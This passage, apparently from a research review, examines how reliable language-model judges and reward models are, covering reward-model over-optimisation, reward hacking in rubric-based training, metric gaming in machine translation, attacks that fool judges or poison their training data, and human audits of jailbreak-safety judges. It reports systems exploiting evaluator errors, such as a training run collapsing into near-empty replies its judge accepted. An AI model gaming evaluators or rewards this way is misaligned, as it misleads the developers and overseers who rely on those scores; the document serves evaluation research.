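| Markers around the answer | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.8 | 93.0 |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8 | 92.2 |

Warnings, markers and repeated instructions did not disrupt normal judging, but they did not make attacks less successful either. The perplexity filters stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they also blocked more than half of the honest answers. Li and colleagues consider the language-model detector the best compromise, but it rejected a third of honest answers on average, and its results varied widely between language pairs. None of the attackers adapted to the defence, so an attacker who did might succeed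 more often than these figures suggest.

Committees of different models have given stronger protection. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of security and judges. In one, attackers evaded individual defences 32 to 67 per cent of the time, but committees of seven different models reduced their success to 10 to 19 per cent. A committee can correct errors that five votes from the same judge would repeat, provided that its members have different weaknesses, but often they do not. LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each accepted more than half of the near-empty replies on the multi-subject set, so a majority of the three would probably have accepted many of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

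An attacker may also interfere with the judge before it reads any answer. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, one research team tripled the score of an attacker's model by poisoning 1 per cent of the judge's training data. Another team edited the judge's rubric, which lowered the judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9 per cent, although it still did well on the benchmark meant to validate it. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals, so an ordinary review would probably have approved them.

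## When systems are trained or selected against the evaluator

Unlike the adversarial tests, optimisation can exploit an evaluator's weak points without anyone deliberately looking for them. A developer who generates many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one is more likely to get a good output, but also more likely to get one that the evaluator overrates. The kept outputs are therefore not a fair sample of what the system writes, and the evaluator may be less accurate on them than on ordinary outputs.

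Suppose that each bad output has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing. If a system makes 100 independent attempts at a question and all are bad, the evaluator has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of rejecting them all and a 63 per cent chance of passing at least one. Success rates in safety testing are inflated in the same way when testers make many attempts and a judge counts the successes. This effect depends on the evaluator's errors being independent across attempts. If the evaluator were always fooled on one question in 100 and never on the rest, more attempts would not raise the share of questions on which a bad output passes above 1 per cent.

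When outputs are selected by score, their scores tend to overstate their quality. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, but only half of that lead, about 1.8 points, comes from quality. Choosing by true quality would have gained 2.5 points. In this simple case, more selection still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as the search reaching outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from.

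### Measuring over-optimisation

Quality does fall in practice, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens. People would have had to provide a huge number of ratings, so the OpenAI team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

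They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved the outputs from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

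which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to around 200 billion answers, so in practice nobody would reach the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

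Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold, though the researchers note that some of OpenAI's other findings contradicted this. Training on the same data four times did not help, but using four times as much new data did.

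A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. Penalising KL divergence during training, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model is a convenient stand-in for people, but it shares its architecture with the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. Human labels can also differ from what people really want, and the experiment cannot measure that difference.

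### How much data supports how much optimisation

Later work kept the design but changed what it could predict. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived an upper limit on the true gain:

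gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimising further cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A developer should therefore decide how far to optimise based on how much data the evaluator was trained on, rather than follow a fixed rule.

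Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit set by the data only slowly. Doubling that limit would require 2pM to rise from about a thousand to about a trillion.

The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score over selections from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so returns to increasing M diminish sharply for this proxy, but the exact form of the relationship is uncertain. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

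However, Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They also reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model with reinforcement learning, and no people took part.

A review of other studies found the same rise and fall when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or lowering scores where a reward model is uncertain, can reduce the damage.

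### Translations chosen by a metric

There is evidence from human raters in machine translation. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system generates many translations of a sentence, uses a metric to score each against all the others as references, and outputs the one with the best average score. A simpler method scores every candidate with a reference-free metric and outputs the best.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) applied both methods to 128 candidates per text from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs for MBR decoding with four metrics. The first row shows ordinary "greedy" decoding, in which the model picks the most probable word at each step.

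| Translations chosen by | MetricX-23 (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET, 2022 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET, 2022 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric's score was highest for the translations selected with that metric. XCOMET-XXL scores rose by 7.6 points when XCOMET-XXL was used to select the translations, but by only 2.4 when COMET was used. The table also shows that selecting with MetricX raised XCOMET-XXL scores while lowering chrF by nearly seven points. This already casts doubt on the assumption, often made by researchers, that evaluating with a different metric avoids the bias from selection.

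To find out which metric was right, Kovacs and colleagues collected professional-style error annotations for 400 source texts in each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking every translation of a given text. Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese–English, raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored them significantly better.

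In one Chinese sentence, a seller has not yet shipped an item but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. In MBR decoding, MetricX compares candidates only with one another, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many candidates share can be selected. The team found no clear effect of domain, though it had suspected that unfamiliar domains, such as speech transcripts, caused the poor results.

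Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR selection used to help by improving fluency, but that modern language models are already fluent, so the loss of accuracy now outweighs the benefit. Each translation had only one rater, and all the translations came from one model.

Combining metrics helped. The best combination ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters scored its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding overall. The out-of-stock translation, for instance, had scored low on both CometKiwi and COMET, so a combination that included them could avoid it.

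### Metric-trained systems at WMT

The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* used a similar remedy. For most languages, it averaged the scores of three trained metrics and two prompted judges. The competition's organisers warned that this would only partly help, because trained metrics tend to agree with one another and some entrants had used one of the judging methods as a reward in training.

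Human raters later confirmed the problem. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that a 7-billion-parameter system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on automatic scores in every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from XCOMET-XXL and a prompted judge. The table shows how human raters scored it in five of the pairs where it had come first. Scores run from 0 to 100. Ranks are given as ranges where differences were not significant, and human translations are ranked alongside the systems where available.

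| English into | Human rank | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry in ten language pairs among systems limited to open data and at most 20 billion parameters, but the automatic ranking overstated its lead nearly everywhere. Kocmi and colleagues say only that its training "may" explain this, and they observed similar falls for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection. A second likely cause of the Egyptian Arabic result is that the system produced Modern Standard Arabic, which metrics that do not take the target language as an input would probably miss.

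Selection need not rely on such scores. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that a round-robin vote, which compares candidates with one another, agreed much better with human judgement than standard metric-based selection. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial phrases barely affect comparisons, but the result does not show how the vote would behave if developers trained a system to win it.

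### Re-scoring with an independent judge

Developers now also train language models on rubric scores from a prompted judge, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. One such run, described above, collapsed into near-empty replies that its judge accepted. Less obvious failures are harder to detect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

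score = true quality + bias + noise,

and defines reward hacking, the exploitation of a judge's errors in training, as growth in the bias term. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell this growth from real improvement.

Scoring outputs with a second judge can help show whether a gain is specific to the judge used in training. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the average score Gemini gave rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4 mini judged new responses from the models before and after training, the gain was 0.023, which was not statistically significant.

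Rao and Callison-Burch treat this comparison as only a probe, because both the responses and the judge had changed. The gain of 0.039 is also probably somewhat too high, because they measured the model at ten points in training and reported the one with the highest validation score. The gain might therefore have shrunk on new responses even with Gemini as the judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the first difficulty by re-scoring the same responses with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and using their unanimous verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another family every 20 training steps, on prompts unlike those used in training. Two judges may differ in strictness from the start, so a gap between their scores that widens during training is better evidence of hacking than a gap measured once.

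Both papers treat the stronger judges as a reference, not as the truth. By the formula above, the gap between two judges changes only if their biases change by different amounts. If both overrate long answers, a model can learn to write longer ones and raise both scores equally, and re-scoring will not detect the inflation.

### Training with several judges

The choice of judge also affects how good the trained model becomes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five judges, keeping the rubrics and method the same. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

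They then tried pairs of judges.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed cases | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, without disputed cases | 0.364 |

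A plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Liu and colleagues give more weight to the more confident judge, using the weight 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is calculated from the probabilities each judge assigns to the marks 1 to 5. Suppose one judge assigns a 90 per cent probability to a 4 and 10 per cent to a 3, while another is split evenly between 1 and 5. Their expected marks are 3.9 and 3, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.2. The weighted mark is 3.7, against a plain average of 3.45. If the judges' marks differ by more than a set threshold, the training update excludes the response.

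Neither step was reliable alone. Weighting without dropping disputed cases gave a lower score than either judge alone. Dropping disputed cases helped Gemini and DeepSeek, but with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini it gave only 0.295. The score was also sensitive to the threshold. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a threshold of 0.30 of the scale raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but 0.25 and 0.35 both lowered it. The team chose the threshold on prompts from the same benchmark, so some of the reported gain may again come from selection.

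On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not significant over five training runs. The medical result has better support in one respect, because the combined method still came first when a second model evaluated the responses. GPT-4o mini had been both a training judge and the HealthBench evaluator, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from another family, re-score the saved responses.

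Combining judges cannot remove a bias they share. Training lengthened the average answer from 1,610 characters to 4,260 with DeepSeek as the judge and to 3,869 with GPT-4o mini. Two judges that both reward length will seldom disagree about a padded answer, so neither weighting nor dropping disputed cases would stop answers from getting longer. A direct penalty on length worked better, and with GPT-4o mini as the judge it kept answers to 1,815 characters on average and raised the score on the 1,000-prompt test from 0.296 to 0.314.

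## Audits with human labels under real conditions of use

In an audit, researchers take generated texts that an evaluator scores in ordinary use, have people label them, and compare the evaluator's verdicts with the labels. This can reveal errors that re-scoring with a second judge would miss because both judges make them. The researchers don't insert errors or rewrite the texts, so the mistakes are those that real systems make. Labelling is expensive, so people can label only a few thousand texts, and the researchers' choice of texts can change the result as much as the evaluator does.

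Many audits concern safety testing, where a judge's mistakes directly affect published figures. A tester sends a chatbot harmful requests, often worded to get past its refusals, and a judge decides which replies are harmful. The success rate is the share of requests that produce a reply judged harmful. Researchers use it to compare different chatbots and different methods of eliciting harmful replies.

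### The Coin Flip audit

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They put these to four open models: Gemma 3 (1 billion and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 3 (32 billion). They used five methods to elicit harmful responses, including asking directly.

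The design covers three shifts between the data used to validate safety judges and the data they evaluate in testing. An elicitation method can distort the replies, each generating model has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. The judges that Singh and colleagues fine-tuned had already lost accuracy on unseen questions, but those questions had known answers.

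People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A reply that seemed to engage but avoided helping got a 2, and partial help with heavy caveats got a 3. Scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model complied, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 replies, and labellers hired through a commercial service labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The team checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of their harmful-or-harmless decisions.

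Schwinn and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges trained for safety work: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They calculated accuracy on a subset of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for every combination of model and method, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Three of the four judges scored 51, 54 and 59 per cent overall.

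Accuracy varied with all three shifts, and the shifts interacted. When the testers made their requests directly, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45 per cent of Llama's replies and 58 per cent of the larger Gemma model's. On average, the smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also differed between subject categories and varied considerably between individual requests.

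Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge on Llama's replies, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the elicitation method.

Averaging the judges' scores did not help much either. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement among the judges as

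S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful. Four identical verdicts give 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.19, and an even split gives 0. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's precision

A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that really are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues use it to correct reported success rates:

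corrected rate = reported rate × precision.

Suppose a judge's labels give method A a 90 per cent success rate and method B a 60 per cent rate. If the judge's precision is 0.3 on A's replies and 0.7 on B's, the corrected rates are 27 and 42 per cent, so B is more effective. Schwinn and colleagues found a similar reversal for Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. As the calculation in the previous section suggests, many attempts give a judge many chances to make a mistake.

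One recommendation is that testers collect several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply independently has a 0.3 chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of three is harmful is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The benefit is smaller if the judge makes the same mistake on every reply about that subject.

The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. For that, a tester also needs the judge's recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags. The share of replies that are both harmful and flagged equals the true rate times recall, and also the reported rate times precision, so

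true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both quantities on 596 replies that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people labelled each reply, and about 45 per cent of the replies were harmful. The last two columns of the table, derived from Gao's figures, give the percentage of replies that each judge would report as harmful before and after the precision correction.

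| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 | 44 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 | 3 |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful replies. It makes the figures from the prompted judges less accurate, because these judges already report too few harmful replies. The judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so a better prompt might raise their recall.

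Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. If a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful replies and 10 per cent of harmless ones, its precision is 90 per cent when half of all replies are harmful, 50 per cent when one in ten is, and 8 per cent when one in a hundred is. A tester therefore cannot reuse a precision figure from another study. Gao recommends measuring precision on a labelled sample of the data being judged.

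### What the near-chance accuracy means

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do little better than chance in adversarial safety testing. However, their labellers saw only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The team filtered the replies because most attacks fail and it did not want to spend its budget on labelling obvious refusals. Those refusals are easy to classify, so leaving them out can make a good judge look poor.

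Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge flags 90 of the harmful replies and 90 of the harmless ones. It is right about 900 replies, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. A second judge that gives exactly the same verdicts has the same accuracy. But if people label only the 180 replies that the first judge flagged, the second judge's measured accuracy is 50 per cent, because it calls all of them harmful and only half are.

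The figures of 51 to 59 per cent therefore measure how well the four judges tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms. This is much harder than telling harmful replies from the refusals that make up most of a real test. The same selection could also lower the area under the ROC curve, because it removes the replies that are easiest to separate.

The audit does not cover harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled them. A success rate corrected only for precision may therefore be too low.

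The audit's best evidence that success rates are inflated is that people judged only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flagged replies to be harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78 per cent) and 5,205 harmless ones (22 per cent), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6 per cent of the 6,642 replies. The paper also reports that the number of replies falls with each step from score 1 to score 5, so the three harmful scores could account for at most 60 per cent of the total, which rules out 78. The lack of easy negatives does not weaken the evidence of inflation, because a success rate counts flagged replies, but the exact share applies only to this mixture of models and methods.

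Balancing the classes was reasonable, because a judge that called every reply harmless would have scored 78 per cent on the full set. But the resulting accuracy figures do not estimate how often a judge errs in use. Balancing alone also cannot explain the low scores. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested two of the same judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful, from a collection that StrongREJECT had not filtered. HarmBench's classifier scored 83 per cent and LlamaGuard-3 scored 92. The lower scores in the Coin Flip audit could come from the filter, the three shifts or both. Labelling some of the unflagged replies would help to separate these causes.

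*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with breaches of research integrity, includes an audit of two leading general models prompted to act as judges, unlike the four judges above. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8 per cent of the valid cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5 per cent. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, where the human labellers also agreed least with one another. The two audits are compatible, because research misconduct is a different kind of harm from those in HarmBench and no judge had filtered the *SciIntBench* responses. But the results show that adversarial framing does not always reduce a strong judge's performance to chance.

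An audit can also check whether a study's conclusion holds when human labels replace the judge's verdicts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether models that share a pretraining run are vulnerable to the same prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models, without first filtering them by a judge's verdict. By their labels, the correlation between models was 0.156 higher when the models shared a run. By the verdicts of WildGuard, the study's judge, it was 0.203 higher. WildGuard therefore found an effect in the same direction but may have exaggerated its size, although the uncertainty around 0.156 includes 0.203. Before discussing their differences, the two labellers agreed only moderately on what counted as a refusal, with a kappa of 0.65.

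### The two datasets

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets, one of which, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests out of 100 on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these requests rises to 70 per cent, from a baseline that the paper gives as 57 per cent in one place and 53 in another. Some of the increase is automatic, because the researchers selected the requests using the same judges' results. A new judge would provide a fairer test. Testers who use only these requests will also learn less about the kinds of harm that are difficult to judge.

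JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. To check whether such replies are hard for judges in general, the team measured each judge's accuracy on cases that the other three all got wrong. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51 to 59 per cent, but their accuracy on these cases was between 17 and 30 per cent. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed about the same. A committee of these judges would therefore repeat many of the same mistakes.

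### Stories and apologies

Eiras and colleagues also studied how style affects safety judges. They had a language model rewrite the 100 replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing any judge's verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99 per cent of the time. In a separate test, they left each reply unchanged but added harmless text before and after it. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each judge missed.

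| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 100 |

The set contains only 50 harmful replies, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase represents 12 replies. Even so, the story style made three of the four judges miss more harm, while bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies but missed all the harmful ones when they were surrounded by harmless text. The HarmBench classifier was robust to that change but was the most affected by the story style. Neither a judge's accuracy on the original replies nor its result on one robustness test would have predicted its results on the other tests.

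Wording typical of refusals can also mislead a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 prompted judges which of two replies was safer, with a tie allowed. In one test the replies were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to help, so the right verdict was a tie. The version with the apology had a win rate 97 percentage points above its loss rate when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 83 points above when GPT-4o was. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

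In the second test, which was closer to real use, the judges compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every reply from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 13 with GPT-4o. The effect is much smaller than 97 points because real replies also differ in content. It could still reverse a close comparison, and it would make a chatbot that apologises and then complies look safer than it is.

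In this setting, making replies longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. For several judges, the order of the two replies had a larger effect than the apology, with a shift of 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had three people label each of 2,303 pairs. The model judges agreed with the majority label 62 to 71 per cent of the time. The larger model in each family usually agreed more than the smaller one, but was not consistently less sensitive to wording or order. A jury of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than most single judges but was still affected by apologies and order. When Gao's human annotators checked 80 harmful replies with added harmless text, an opening refusal misled one of them too, in two cases.

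### New words and other definitions of harm

Judges also have to evaluate text containing words that appeared after their training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, collected 194 English requests whose safety depends on slang or events from after July 2024. They tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, against the labels of professional annotators. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, a relative gain of about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. With relevant explanations, some smaller models performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

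The judges adapted much less well to a new definition of harm. A news organisation may allow descriptions of violence that a general chatbot should refuse, and a service in one country may prohibit discussion of alcohol that is acceptable elsewhere. When Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy in the prompt, the judges' verdicts mostly still followed the definition learned in training.

This gives another possible reason for low scores in the Coin Flip audit. Its labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions would fail. A judge trained to look for usable harmful content would disagree with some of those labels without misreading the reply. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking people to label the same replies under each judge's own definition.

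### Fields where experts disagree

In expert fields, the human labels may be uncertain. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of automatic weather reporting, three meteorologists marked 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral. Pairs of experts agreed on 46 to 57 per cent of the claims. The judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with one expert on 37 per cent and with another on 63 per cent, so its apparent accuracy depended heavily on which expert supplied the labels. Most disagreements involved the neutral category, and reversals between "supported" and "refuted" were rare. Agreement was highest between the majority verdict of three judges and the majority verdict of the three experts.

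For this reason, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends that studies report agreement among experts before agreement between a judge and experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five domain experts relabelled samples of the judges' decisions without seeing the verdicts. On all three kinds of decision, the judges' agreement with experts fell within the range of agreement among the experts. Such a result is less reassuring when experts often disagree with one another. In the weather audit, for example, a judge could have passed the same test by agreeing with experts on fewer than half of the claims.

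Medicine has been studied more widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies and finds that LLM judges show moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but that agreement varies widely between tasks, rubrics and models.

Overall agreement can also hide a tendency to approve everything. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96 per cent of the correct feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the incorrect feedback.

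### Languages other than English

Human labels are scarcer outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned language models as judges. Only 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge. The paper warns that researchers tend to trust judges too much in languages where nobody has properly checked them.

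Without labels, researchers can at least check whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its kappa was only 0.54 on yes-or-no verdicts for one dataset and 0.32 on grades for another.

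A judge's consistency across languages is a poor substitute for accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured both on six multilingual datasets with known answers. Its untuned judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but was right only 56.2 per cent of the time. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, its kappa was 0.24 and it was right 74.5 per cent of the time. The accuracies are not directly comparable because the datasets differ in difficulty, but a judge can clearly repeat the same wrong verdict across languages.

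## What theory guarantees, and what shift takes away

An audit measures a judge's errors on a few thousand texts that people have labelled. Testers want to apply those measurements to the far larger number of texts that only the judge has scored. Statistical theory shows when this is valid and how much human labelling a judge can save.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes or fails each output. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it passes. If θ is the true share of good outputs, then

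observed pass rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 passes 40 per cent of outputs, the corrected rate is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 37.5 per cent.

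The two error rates are estimated from human labels. If people labelled 100 good and 100 bad outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95 per cent margin of between five and six points on either side of the 37.5, even with an unlimited number of judged outputs. This margin is about twice the size of the correction.

The labelled sample need not contain the same share of good outputs as the data in use. Suppose half of the labelled outputs are good. This judge would pass exactly half of them, because its errors would cancel out. Subtracting its average error would therefore leave the 40 per cent unchanged, while the formula would still give 37.5 per cent. The precision correction in the Coin Flip audit lacks this advantage, because precision changes with the share of harmful replies.

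The formula does require the TPR and FPR to stay the same, an assumption that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls confusion-matrix stability. If the FPR has risen unnoticed to 0.3, the true rate is (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 16.7 per cent. The tester would still report 37.5 per cent, more than twice the true rate, and could not detect the mistake from the pass rate.

In general, an unnoticed rise of e in the FPR inflates the corrected rate by

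(1 − θ) × e / (TPR − FPR),

where the TPR and FPR are the old values. Weak judges are therefore risky to correct. If half the outputs are good, a rise of 0.05 in the FPR adds 3 points when TPR − FPR is 0.8, but 25 points when it is 0.1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction's sampling error on the condition that the two rates differ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method as an alternative.

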